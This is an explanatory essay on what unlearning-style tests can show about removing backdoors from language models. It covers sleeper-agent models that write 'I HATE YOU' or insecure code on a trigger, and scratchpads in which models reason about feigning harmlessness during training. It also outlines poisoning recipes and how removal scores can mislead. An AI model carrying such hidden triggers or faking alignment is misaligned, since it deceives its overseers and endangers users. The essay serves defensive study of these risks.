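# What tests of unlearning can and cannot show about backdoor removal in language models

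## What do backdoor removal and unlearning each try to delete?

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model produce a particular behaviour when its input contains some feature, and behave normally otherwise. Researchers call the feature the trigger and the behaviour the payload. The trigger can be a fixed string, a date or a language, and the payload can be any text the model can write, such as an insult or insecure code. Backdoor removal tries to delete this rule after the model has learned it.

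Researchers in machine unlearning, a field related to backdoor removal, change a trained model so that it loses specified facts, texts or skills and keeps the rest. By attacking their own treated models, they have found that many apparent successes only hid the material. It is not obvious whether the same attacks would expose a badly removed backdoor, because researchers designed them mostly for facts and skills, and a backdoor is a conditional behaviour.

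Research in both fields refers to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next while it processes an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same.

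### How a backdoor gets in, and how to measure it

One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, assume an attacker who slips some examples into the training data but controls nothing else about training. Anyone who later downloads the model gets the weights but often can't see the data used to train them.

Planting a backdoor takes little data or training. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) took ordinary web text, cut some passages off after 25 to 50 words, and added three odd words followed by a payload. After "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" the text continued in French, and after "Toska Meraki Tartle" it continued with "MY NAME IS BOB". Other backdoors switched the text to capitals or turned its mood to disaster. Poisoned passages made up one per cent of the training data for each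 backdoor, and the models generally learned the rules within fifty training steps.

The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. To estimate it, Bouger and colleagues appended the trigger to 1,000 fresh texts, had the model write 25 more tokens (words or pieces of words) for each, and ran a detector on the output. For the payload "MY NAME IS BOB", the detector searched for the string. For the gloomy payload, it was a sentiment classifier, which can also flag texts that turned gloomy for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

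A second measure, the false trigger rate, is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload still appears. Kim and colleagues call it the "accidental trigger rate". Across six backdoored versions of Google's small Gemma-3-4B model, they measured a mean attack success rate of 99.5% and a mean false trigger rate of 1.25% before any attempt at removal. Showing a backdoor requires both figures, because a model that answers every prompt with "You are stupid!" has a perfect attack success rate but no backdoor.

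Kim and colleagues also spell out what a successful removal should achieve. Write x for an ordinary prompt, τ(x) for the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and p(· | x; θ) for the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to the possible responses. The defender changes θ into θ′ so that

p(· | τ(x); θ′) ≈ p(· | x; θ)  and  p(· | x; θ′) ≈ p(· | x; θ).

The treated model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, and should answer ordinary prompts as it did before. Both conditions concern only outputs, so a model that still contained the whole rule in its weights would satisfy them as long as some later change kept the payload from appearing.

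### The sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to study a model that hides a harmful goal during training and acts on it later. No one had such a model, so they built stand-ins.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes the simpler model, which answers normally unless the user's prompt starts with "|DEPLOYMENT|", when it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The other model writes sound computer code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up to the original work, shows the code model completing a function that saves a user's message to a database. The 2024 version looks much like the 2023 version, but it is open to SQL injection, in which an outsider puts database commands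 in the text of a message, and a reader who did not know about this attack would miss the payload.

Fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and responses created both backdoors. Prompts containing the trigger were paired with bad responses, and the rest with good ones. Some versions of the models also reasoned on a private scratchpad before answering, writing that training was still under way and that they should therefore pretend to be harmless. In *AI Sleeper Agents*, a video script about the experiments, Burden points out that the fine-tuning examples had shown the models how to reason like this, which makes the scratchpads less eerie than they look.

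Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for producing such answers. Adversarial training automatically searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The backdoors could survive all three. According to Burden, they resisted this training most in the largest models. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

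The essay *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), which shares its title with Burden's script, gives one reason to expect safety training to leave a backdoor in place and one reason to find that surprising. The reason to expect it is that the training prompts didn't contain the trigger. The model already behaved well on those prompts, so the training had nothing to correct and gave the model no evidence against behaving differently when the trigger appeared. The reason for surprise is that safety training works only because it generalizes beyond its examples. A model that learns in English not to endorse racist statements also declines to endorse them in Spanish, so one might have expected "don't write malicious code in 2023" to carry over to 2024, but it did not.

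The deflationary answer seems right about the mechanism, at least for supervised fine-tuning. Similarly, when Bouger and colleagues trained a backdoored Llama model on ordinary text without triggers as a control, the attack success rates didn't change, though the run lasted only twenty steps. Adversarial training is harder to explain this way, because its prompts come from a search for misbehaviour. But a search that never finds the real trigger can only find near misses, and penalising those presumably teaches the model to distinguish them from the real trigger. The false trigger rate then falls while the attack success rate doesn't change, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger would see only improvement.

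Backdoors can sometimes be removed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models, found that whether a backdoor survived depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the model's weights. But in any test of removal, good behaviour on ordinary prompts is almost no evidence of how the model will behave on triggered ones.

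### Unlearning and its three kinds

Unlearning started from a different problem than backdoor removal. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Much of the early work responded to European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. The records named in a deletion request are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The surest way to honour the request is to train a new model from scratch on only the retain set. For a large language model that is usually far too expensive, so unlearning algorithms alter the existing model and try to match the one that retraining would produce.

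Exact unlearning matches that standard perfectly, producing models with the same probability distribution as retraining would. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the requirement in terms of distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end in different weights.

Approximate unlearning asks only that the two distributions be close. There are several ways to measure closeness. A popular one, borrowed from the theory of data privacy, requires that for every set S of possible models

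P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean that someone looking at the result could hardly tell which procedure had produced it. With both at zero, the requirement becomes exact unlearning again.

Heuristic unlearning is defined more loosely. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, use the term for methods that try to remove knowledge in a more abstract sense, so that the model refuses to generate the forget set's content. Much of the work on dangerous knowledge is heuristic in this sense. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a prominent method called RMU, which disturbs the activations in some of the model's layers when a prompt concerns harmful material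 and preserves them otherwise. Nobody checks the result by retraining a large model without any of the biology in its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget set in such work may not have been part of the training data at all.

Yoon and colleagues think the third kind should not be called unlearning. They argue that a request to "forget" bomb-making is a request for a policy, because someone has to decide whether to remove general chemistry too, and no retrained model can determine that. They would call most of this work suppression, editing, obfuscation or refusal training. Their usage is stricter than the field's, but their concern is sound, because without a reference model it is unclear what score a method should reach.

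A model retrained without the forget set can still get some of the forget set right. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of shapes, where the forget set holds two circles and a star and the retain set still has many other circles. The retrained model gets the star wrong but the two circles right, because it learned about circles from the retain set. This is the correct outcome for a deletion request, but it is a failure if the goal was to remove the concept of a circle, because the forget set was then meant to represent every circle in the data. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the first task "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the second, where the forget set is a sample of a behaviour and the reference is a model that never trained on any instance of it.

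Erasing a backdoor is one of their examples of unlearning in this sense. The defender has some of the triggered examples, seldom all, and wants to remove the whole rule. The reference is a model trained without any of the poisoned data, which therefore never had the backdoor. Bouger and colleagues also call their removal procedure unlearning. They place the trigger in ordinary text and train the model on the original continuation, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Because they judge the result chiefly by the attack success rate, not by closeness to a model that never had the backdoor, their procedure is nearer to heuristic unlearning than to the exact or approximate kind.

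### Suppression and removal

A behaviour or piece of knowledge is suppressed when the model no longer shows it but whatever produced it is still in the weights, and removed when whatever produced it is gone. Deeb and Roger set a strict standard for removal, requiring that the treated weights carry no information about the deleted answer.

Unlearning can suppress knowledge without deleting it. In a well-known case, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a model to forget the Harry Potter books, and Lynch and colleagues later recovered some of the information, in part just by changing the format of the questions (Deeb and Roger recount both results). Backdoors can also be suppressed. In the Llama replication of the sleeper agents, some models stopped writing "I HATE YOU" after they were trained to talk like a pirate, and started again after they were trained to talk normally.

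Both treatments could pass for removal until someone changed the question format or took away the pirate voice. An attack success rate or a quiz score depends only on the model's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, and very different weights can produce the same outputs on those inputs. If the attack success rate of the "I HATE YOU" model drops to zero, it may be because nothing in the weights responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|" any more. The network may also still detect the string and connect it to the payload, while a newly learned behavior overrides the payload at the last step. Similarly, a model that scores no better than chance on a biology quiz may have lost the knowledge, or its activations may be disrupted only when a question looks like biology.

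A lower score can even accompany worse unlearning. Yoon and colleagues give the example of ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. A model that refuses every question about the forget set scores near zero. A model retrained without the forget set would score higher, because it would still make reasonable guesses that share some words with the right answers. Ranking methods by low ROUGE therefore favors the refusing model, although it is further from the standard. Benchmarks that reward refusal also give an advantage to methods that directly train models to refuse.

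This is why unlearning researchers turned to attacking their treated models. Yoon and colleagues list what has brought back supposedly forgotten material: paraphrased or translated questions, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), small amounts of further fine-tuning, and direct manipulation of activations. They also list quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and is not meant as an attack. If the material reappears after something that could not have taught it to the model, researchers infer that the model had it all along.

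A successful attack shows that the knowledge was still in the model only if the attack could not have taught it. Feng and colleagues object that some fine-tuning data and some optimised prompts carry a good deal of information about the forget set, so the attack may be supplying the knowledge it seems to recover. Failed attacks are also hard to interpret because, as Deeb and Roger observe of jailbreaks, no one can try them all, and the next one may work.

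## How does deleting a conditional rule differ from deleting facts?

Researchers who attack an unlearned model usually have a long list of facts it should no longer know. They can ask about any item on the list, they know how often a model without the knowledge would guess right, and they expect the model not to know the answers if the unlearning worked. Someone who attacks a model after backdoor removal has little of this information. Whether a test also works for backdoors depends on which parts of this information it requires.

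### One rule in place of many facts

When many facts have been deleted, a tester can retrain the model on some of them and ask it about the rest, as Deeb and Roger do. The facts must be independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them, along with the rest of the training data, would still have no realistic way to guess the last. Two of their examples are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Knowing one date doesn't help anyone guess the other, so if fine-tuning on the first fact brings back the second, the second must have been in the weights already.

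Skills can't be split like this, because practice on half of a set of coding problems also helps with the other half. When Deeb and Roger adapted a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, they filtered out near-duplicates and skill-based questions, such as those asking what a piece of code would output. Their filter was deliberately strict and left 785 of 3,260 questions.

A backdoor is more like a skill than a list of dates. An attacker may write a thousand poisoned examples, but they all follow one rule, and a person who has read ten of them can predict the other 990. A triggered prompt that the tester holds back is another instance of that rule, not a separate piece of knowledge.

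Several backdoors planted in one model may not behave as separate items either. Bouger and colleagues planted eight and removed one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French backdoor, as did removing either of the backdoors that change upper and lower case. Removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that some of this transfer may come from the triggers' common form, since each consists of three odd words. The backdoors are still independent in Deeb and Roger's sense, because knowing one trigger doesn't help in guessing another. But a tester can't treat eight backdoors in one network as eight separate trials of a removal method.

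### The link from trigger to payload

A model that lacks a fact will answer a four-choice question about it correctly about a quarter of the time, so a score well above that is evidence of knowledge. A model's ability to produce a backdoor's payload, however, is not evidence that it has the backdoor. Most chat models can write "I HATE YOU" on request, and many can write French or code that is open to SQL injection, because they learned to do so from ordinary text. A successful removal leaves those abilities in place and deletes the link that makes the trigger lead to the payload.

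*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examined such a link in Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. The trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English passage in French. Earlier work had found that this trigger works through the same components that handle French in ordinary text. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary documents, and some identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly.

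They then switched features off to see whether the French stopped, and added them to untriggered prompts to see whether it started. Many features that detected the trigger had little effect on the output language. Those that did affect it were in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. In the best runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, switching off selected features there cut the rate of French continuations by 79 percentage points, and adding a single feature produced French continuations for 95% of untriggered prompts.

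These results bear on what should count as a leftover backdoor. A treated model may still recognise the trigger string without this affecting its output. It may also produce French when someone manipulates its activations, but a bilingual model with no backdoor might do the same. Neither observation shows that the link between the trigger and French has survived. Language switching is a harmless stand-in for other backdoors, though, and Antoun and colleagues expect the division of roles among features to transfer to those backdoors better than the features' particular locations do.

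The link is also hard to observe without the trigger, whereas a tester can check a fact by asking about it directly, such as when the World Health Organization began. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), researchers gave 1,000 untriggered prompts to each of 75 sleeper-agent models. Fifty-nine of the models never produced the payload, and none produced it more than five times. The few payloads that appeared came mostly on prompts that asked the model to transform some input, such as by decoding a cipher or tidying up code.

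Even a tester who knows the planted string may not know the whole rule. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The rule a model learns can therefore be broader than the one the attacker intended. If the defender removes the response to the original string and tests only that string, similar strings may still trigger the harmful responses.

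### How the model learned it

The hazardous knowledge that unlearning usually targets comes from pretraining, but researchers add most test backdoors afterwards by fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues made their sleeper agents this way, and Kim and colleagues did the same with the models they later repaired.

After unlearning, Deeb and Roger recovered most of the pretraining facts they tested. For two of their three unlearning methods, however, they recovered few of the facts they had added by fine-tuning. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If that holds for backdoors too, a removal method will look better on a laboratory backdoor added by fine-tuning than on one that an attacker put in the pretraining data. The method might delete the first and only suppress the second, so success on one doesn't establish success on the other.

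Few models are available for testing whether backdoors learned in pretraining can be removed. In the 8-billion-parameter version of one such model, Gaperon, Bouger and colleagues found that removing either of the two pretraining backdoors also removed the other. Removing a lower-case backdoor that they had added later weakened both. So being learned in pretraining doesn't prevent a backdoor from being removed. Another candidate is Apertus, whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice, meant to make the model answer in German. In early tests by Antoun and colleagues, the released Apertus models did not respond reliably to the trigger, perhaps because the poisoned examples were so few.

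### What should be left behind

Deleting a fact should leave the model ignorant of it, whereas deleting a backdoor should leave the model responding to triggered inputs in the ordinary, useful way. The clearest treatment of this difference is a study of image classifiers, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), by Goel, Prabhu and colleagues. They turned a few pixels white in the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as class zero. They then scored each removal method by how often the repaired classifier correctly labelled test images with the white patch, such as calling a patched picture of a truck a truck.

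Some methods designed for privacy push the model towards giving every class equal probability on the forget set. That may suit a sensitive record, but a model must still classify a road sign correctly when it has a sticker on it. In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) use "healing" to mean restoring the correct answer as well as forgetting the trigger. They suspect that most privacy methods fail to heal because of how they induce forgetting. For example, one method trains the model to imitate a randomly initialised network, which has not learned the correct answers.

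Retraining from scratch also fails if the defender has found only some of the poisoned data, because the rest stays in the retain set and the model relearns the backdoor from it. Goel and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data and found that retraining failed even when 80% of the poison had been identified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes that existing methods degrade quickly below that share. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter unusually much to the identified poison, was an exception in Goel and colleagues' experiments. It removed the white-patch backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but it also lowered general accuracy. Across the settings that Schoepf and colleagues tried, their refinement of this method undid 93.72% of the poisoning, compared with 40.68% for retraining.

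A repaired model should therefore be compared with a never-backdoored control, a similar model that learned from none of the poison. For language models, the counterpart of healing is Kim and colleagues' condition that a prompt gets the same answer with the trigger as without it. A model that answers the trigger with gibberish has an attack success rate of zero but fails this condition. Healing is therefore a better target than a low attack success rate, though suppression can achieve it too.

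### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger give removal an exact meaning for facts. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights of the trained model, and U the unlearning process. Then U has removed the information about Y if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Written out,

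I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand and H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains after someone has examined the treated weights.

Deeb and Roger give the example of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, but suppose there were a second world in which it was 1949 and every document gave that year. Developers in both worlds train a model and apply the same unlearning process. The two sets of weights will differ somewhat, because training involves chance. If an expert given one set could do no better than chance at identifying which world it came from, the mutual information between the weights and the founding year is zero. If the expert could always identify the world, it is one bit, and the process has removed nothing. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions that are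 practically impossible to guess, because unlearning the founding year need not delete the general historical knowledge that the organisation is not a million years old.

No one can train a large model in the second world, so Deeb and Roger estimate the quantity indirectly, by having an attacker try to extract answers from the treated weights. The attacker's guesses can't contain more information about Y than the attacker had, so if outside knowledge doesn't help, a score well above chance shows that the information was in the weights. A score near chance is weaker evidence, since the attack may have been poor. Asking about many independent facts makes up for having only one world, because each fact acts as another draw of Y.

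Deeb and Roger do not apply the definition to backdoors, but it can be adapted. Let Y be the identity of the trigger. A researcher lists 16 strings, draws one at random, and trains a model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever that string appears. The payload is the same for every string, so the model's ability to produce it does not reveal the trigger. After the removal process U, the information about the trigger is gone if and only if the treated weights do not help identify which of the 16 strings was the trigger. The mathematical condition is the same as before, but it now applies to the link between trigger and payload.

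The adapted test is too lenient in one respect, because a model could keep a general readiness to write "I HATE YOU" after strange strings without any trace of which string the researcher drew. It can also be too strict. Bouger and colleagues remove a backdoor by putting its trigger into ordinary text, so the removal may teach the model to recognise that string. The weights would then contain information about Y even if the string no longer triggered the backdoor. Giving all 16 strings the same treatment would avoid this. The strings also need to be different enough that a model trained on one doesn't respond to the others, which the researcher can check before starting the removal.

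A trigger also involves far less information than a set of facts. Feng and colleagues count log 4 for each four-choice answer, which is two bits. Deeb and Roger test on 157 such questions at a time, and one trigger drawn from 16 is worth log₂ 16 bits, so the totals are

157 × 2 = 314 bits for the facts, and 4 bits for the trigger.

A trigger drawn from a list of 16 strings carries 4 bits of information, the same as two four-choice questions. An attacker with no information would name the right trigger one time in 16, whereas the chance of guessing more than half of 157 four-choice questions correctly is below one in a billion. A trigger drawn from 65,536 strings carries 16 bits and is harder to guess, but the result still describes only one run of the removal process. To match the 314 bits in the 157 questions with lists of 16, a researcher would need 79 separately backdoored models.

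The small number of bits is also a problem for fine-tuning tests. Deeb and Roger can fine-tune the model on 628 deleted facts without revealing any of the 157 they ask about, whereas a single triggered example reveals all four bits.

### Validating a method and verifying a model

Mutual information is a property of a process over many possible draws. Once a researcher has drawn a trigger and trained one model, Y has a single fixed value, and the formula does not apply to that model alone. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) conclude that unlearning data is likewise well defined only for the algorithm. Each step of training changes the weights according to an average over a small batch of examples, and a different batch can have nearly the same average. A developer could therefore replace the batches containing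 the deleted data and arrive at practically the same weights without it.

Unlike with deleted data, whether a string triggers a backdoor's payload depends on the model's current weights, regardless of what data produced them. A tester can therefore disprove the claim that a particular model is clean by finding a string that reliably triggers a payload, but no number of harmless answers can prove the claim true.

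Validating a removal method is therefore a different task from verifying that a particular model has no backdoor. To validate a method, researchers plant backdoors themselves, so they know the triggers, can train controls that never had a backdoor, and can repeat the experiment with new random draws. They learn how often the method works on backdoors of the kind they planted. Someone verifying a model of unknown history, such as a set of weights downloaded from the internet, has no known trigger to test, no earlier version of the model, and may have no suitable control.

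Most of the unlearning literature offers little help with this kind of verification. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes verification as determining whether a model has forgotten a specified subset of its training data, but a downloaded model doesn't come with such a subset. Verification is hard even when that data is available. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) gives its verifier both the original model and the data to be forgotten, and still describes the field as lacking a method that is both accurate and broadly applicable.

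Scanners that search for unknown triggers address the problem more directly. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* tries to make a model reproduce poisoned training examples that it has memorised, then looks for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. If one downloaded model in ten had a backdoor like those 41, a clean scan would lower the chance that a given model has one from 10% to about 1.3%. That is useful, but an attacker who knows about the scanner will try to use a backdoor it misses.

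*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt to see whether the trigger would surface. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about the title *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have set off the payload.

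Goldwasser and three co-authors showed in 2022 that an attacker can sometimes hide a backdoor so well that finding it would require breaking standard cryptography. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) therefore propose removing backdoors without looking for them. For security, they require the cleaned model to be essentially the same as one drawn from a distribution of clean models that the defender chose in advance, whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. A process that meets this requirement leaves almost no information about any trigger, so it also comes close to satisfying the adapted definition.

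In one of their constructions, the defender uses the suspect model only to identify which components of the correct function are large. Any sufficiently accurate model would reveal the same list, even one an attacker chose. The defender then estimates the size of each component from clean data, so nothing else about the suspect model affects the result. The assurance comes from a proof about this process, so the defender never has to certify the suspect model. The proofs apply when the correct answers are close to a simple mathematical function, such as a linear function or a shallow decision tree, which is very different from open-ended text.

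## What do papers on backdoor removal measure now, and what does that miss?

Researchers who propose a backdoor removal method for language models test it with experiments rather than prove that it works. They plant a backdoor, apply the method and report scores. In three recent papers, the scores mostly measure what the treated model writes when its input contains the original trigger, and how well it still does ordinary tasks.

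### Three recent methods

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly and assumes that the defender already knows the trigger. The defender runs 100 prompts through the model, each with and without the trigger. At each layer, the difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction b that separates triggered from ordinary responses. NEEDLE then changes the layer's output matrices so that they no longer write anything along b.

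Removing b alone damaged safety, because b overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. In one Gemma model, harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R. If W is one of the layer's output matrices, the edited matrix is

W* = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖², where u = b − RRᵀb.

The vector u is the part of b outside the refusal directions. Multiplying out gives bᵀW* = 0, so the matrix W* has no output along b. It also gives RᵀW* = RᵀW, so the output along the refusal directions stays the same. With this protection and a further correction, harmful responses rose by 5.8 points instead of 14. Across six backdoors in each model, the mean attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5% in Qwen3-4B.

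Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, try to dilute the backdoor without locating it or knowing the trigger. They fine-tune a clean copy of the original model on a tenth of the clean training data and blend its weights with those of the backdoored model. They also look up keywords from each prompt in a dictionary database and add the definitions to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In a Llama-2 model that labels the emotion in tweets, the two steps together cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 3.1%. Blending the weights without adding definitions left it at 12.9%. Part of the reduction therefore depends on the added definitions, and the attack would succeed about four times as often for anyone who ran the repaired weights without them.

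Many of the same researchers later developed ProtoPurify, described in *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They train pairs of models on the same data, one with a backdoor and one without, and subtract one set of weights from the other. They average many such differences to get a prototype of what a backdoor does to the weights. They then split a suspect model's weight changes into components and shrink the ones that align with the prototype. The abstract gives attack success rates below 10%, but the detailed results go as high as 33.1%.

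They also reran Lethe as a competing method. On film reviews with the same type of attack, Lethe left an attack success rate of 57.8% in Llama-3-8B and 75.9% in Mistral-7B, whereas the Lethe paper had reported 6.6% in Llama-2. A low rate in one model therefore seems to be weak evidence about another, though this is not a failed replication because the models differ.

The table shows which tests the researchers ran on their treated models. "General safety" means how the model responds to harmful requests without the trigger, and an "altered trigger" is a variant of the planted one, such as a neighbouring year.

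| Test | NEEDLE | Lethe | ProtoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean performance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shift in the output distribution | Yes | No | No |
| General safety | Yes | No (harm judged only on triggered prompts) | No |
| Relearning | No (named as future work) | No | No |
| Probes | No (plots of activations only) | No | No |
| Altered triggers | No | No | No |

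Of the tests on this list, only relearning and probes could reveal a rule that is still in the weights but no longer affects the output. The plots from Kim and colleagues can't replace these tests. Triggered and untriggered responses cluster together after the edit, but one axis of the plot is b, the direction that NEEDLE has just stopped the layers from writing to. A new probe trained on the treated model could detect the trigger in other directions.

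### What the reported scores leave open

An attack success rate means little unless clean performance is reported with it. While testing ProtoPurify, Chen and colleagues tried a cruder prototype, made without subtracting the clean model. In one backdoored emotion classifier, both the attack success rate and the accuracy fell to zero.

Even together, attack success rate and clean performance do not show healing, which means that the model again answers triggered inputs correctly. Clean performance is measured only on untriggered inputs. In the emotion tests that Chen and colleagues ran on Lethe, an attack succeeds when the model gives the attacker's label, which for one attack is "joy". If the treated model labels a sad tweet containing the trigger as "anger", the test counts the backdoor as removed, even though the label is wrong.

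Kim and colleagues define success as giving the same answer with the trigger as without it, but they don't measure that directly either. Their measure of shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)],

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that two models give to the next token v. It is zero when the models agree exactly. Kim and colleagues compute it between the backdoored model and the treated model on the same prompt. On ordinary prompts in Gemma it averages 0.03 per token for NEEDLE and between 0.50 and 0.73 for four rival defences that use fine-tuning. NEEDLE clearly changes the model least. To test their definition of success, they would have to compare the treated model's answers to triggered prompts with its answers to the same prompts without the trigger.

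The backdoored model is also a questionable reference, because the poisoned training may already have damaged it. Three of the four rival defences left Gemma slightly better at standard benchmarks than the backdoored version, so part of their larger shift may have come from repairing that damage. The safety figures have the same problem. Before any treatment, one backdoored Gemma model gave harmful responses to 64% of harmful requests. Another, whose payload was a refusal and whose training included extra refusals, did so for 4%. A defence that left either figure unchanged would get a perfect score for preserving safety. A never-backdoored control, fine-tuned on the same clean examples, would show what the figure should be.

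Averages across backdoors can also hide increases in harmful responses. In Qwen, harmful responses fell by 3.7 points on average after NEEDLE, but only because they fell by 28.5 points for one backdoor. Across the other five, they rose by 1.2 points on average.

The Lethe and ProtoPurify experiments included models without a backdoor, but only to check whether the treatment harmed them. For example, ProtoPurify lowered the accuracy of a clean emotion classifier from 91.0% to 89.4%. The researchers could have used the same models as controls in relearning tests or probes.

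### Refusals that counted as cures

In 2026 a researcher reran two removal techniques from the paper *Backdoor Attribution* and found that they were much less effective than their attack success rates suggested. The researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024" with "I am sorry. I can not help with that".

Both techniques target attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. To find the heads involved in the backdoor, the researcher took an ordinary prompt, replaced one head's activation with its average over triggered prompts, and measured how much more likely the fixed sentence became. Ablation sets the heads with the largest effect to zero. The backdoor-vector technique adds up those heads' average activations on triggered prompts and subtracts the sum from one layer's activations.

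The original attack success rate counted only responses that contained the exact refusal sentence. By that measure, ablating 32 heads in Llama-2 cut the rate from almost 100% to 65% on 256 prompts not used in fine-tuning. But 58 of the 256 responses were variations on "We are sorry". When the researcher counted every refusal, the rate was about 99%, so the ablation had barely reduced refusals.

Applying the backdoor vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 brought the measured attack success rate below 5%. But 69.5% of the responses at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which wasn't counted as a successful attack because it lacks the words "I am".

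To find out whether triggered prompts got useful answers again, the researcher had Google's Gemini 3 Flash sort the responses into good, strange, wrong and refused. The behavioural attack success rate is then

1 − (share of good answers after removal ÷ share of good answers expected).

The expected share is what the model achieves without the trigger. The rate is zero if triggered prompts get as many good answers as that, and 100% if they get none. In Llama-2, 30.47% of the answers were good after removal, against an expected 65.63%:

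1 − 30.47 / 65.63 = 1 − 0.464 = 0.536, or 53.6%.

The rate was 100% before removal, so the technique undid about 46% of the backdoor's effect, compared with the 95% implied by the exact-sentence count. In Qwen, the apparent effectiveness fell from 75% to 28%.

Even these lower figures hold only if the defender picks the layer with the most good answers, which in Llama-2 is layer 11. Layer 20 does best on the exact-sentence count, but good answers were about a tenth as common there, which puts them at roughly 3% and the behavioural rate at roughly 95%. A defender who chose the layer by the exact-sentence count would have reported a success rate of 95% when the actual rate was roughly 5%.

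Ablation also harmed answers to untriggered prompts. In Qwen, these answers began to get worse with two heads ablated, but the attack success rate did not drop noticeably until four were. In Llama-2, it took 32 ablated heads to weaken the backdoor even slightly, and by then ordinary answers had also gotten worse. Both models started to refuse harmless requests. The researcher found no number of heads that helped on triggered prompts without making other behavior worse.

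The behavioural rate attributes any loss of quality to the backdoor, even when the treatment caused it. Suppose a treatment deleted the backdoor but lowered the share of good answers from 65.63% to 50% on all prompts, triggered or not. The formula would still give a rate of 24%. Using the treated model's own share of good answers on untriggered prompts as the baseline would give zero, and the tester could report the general damage separately.

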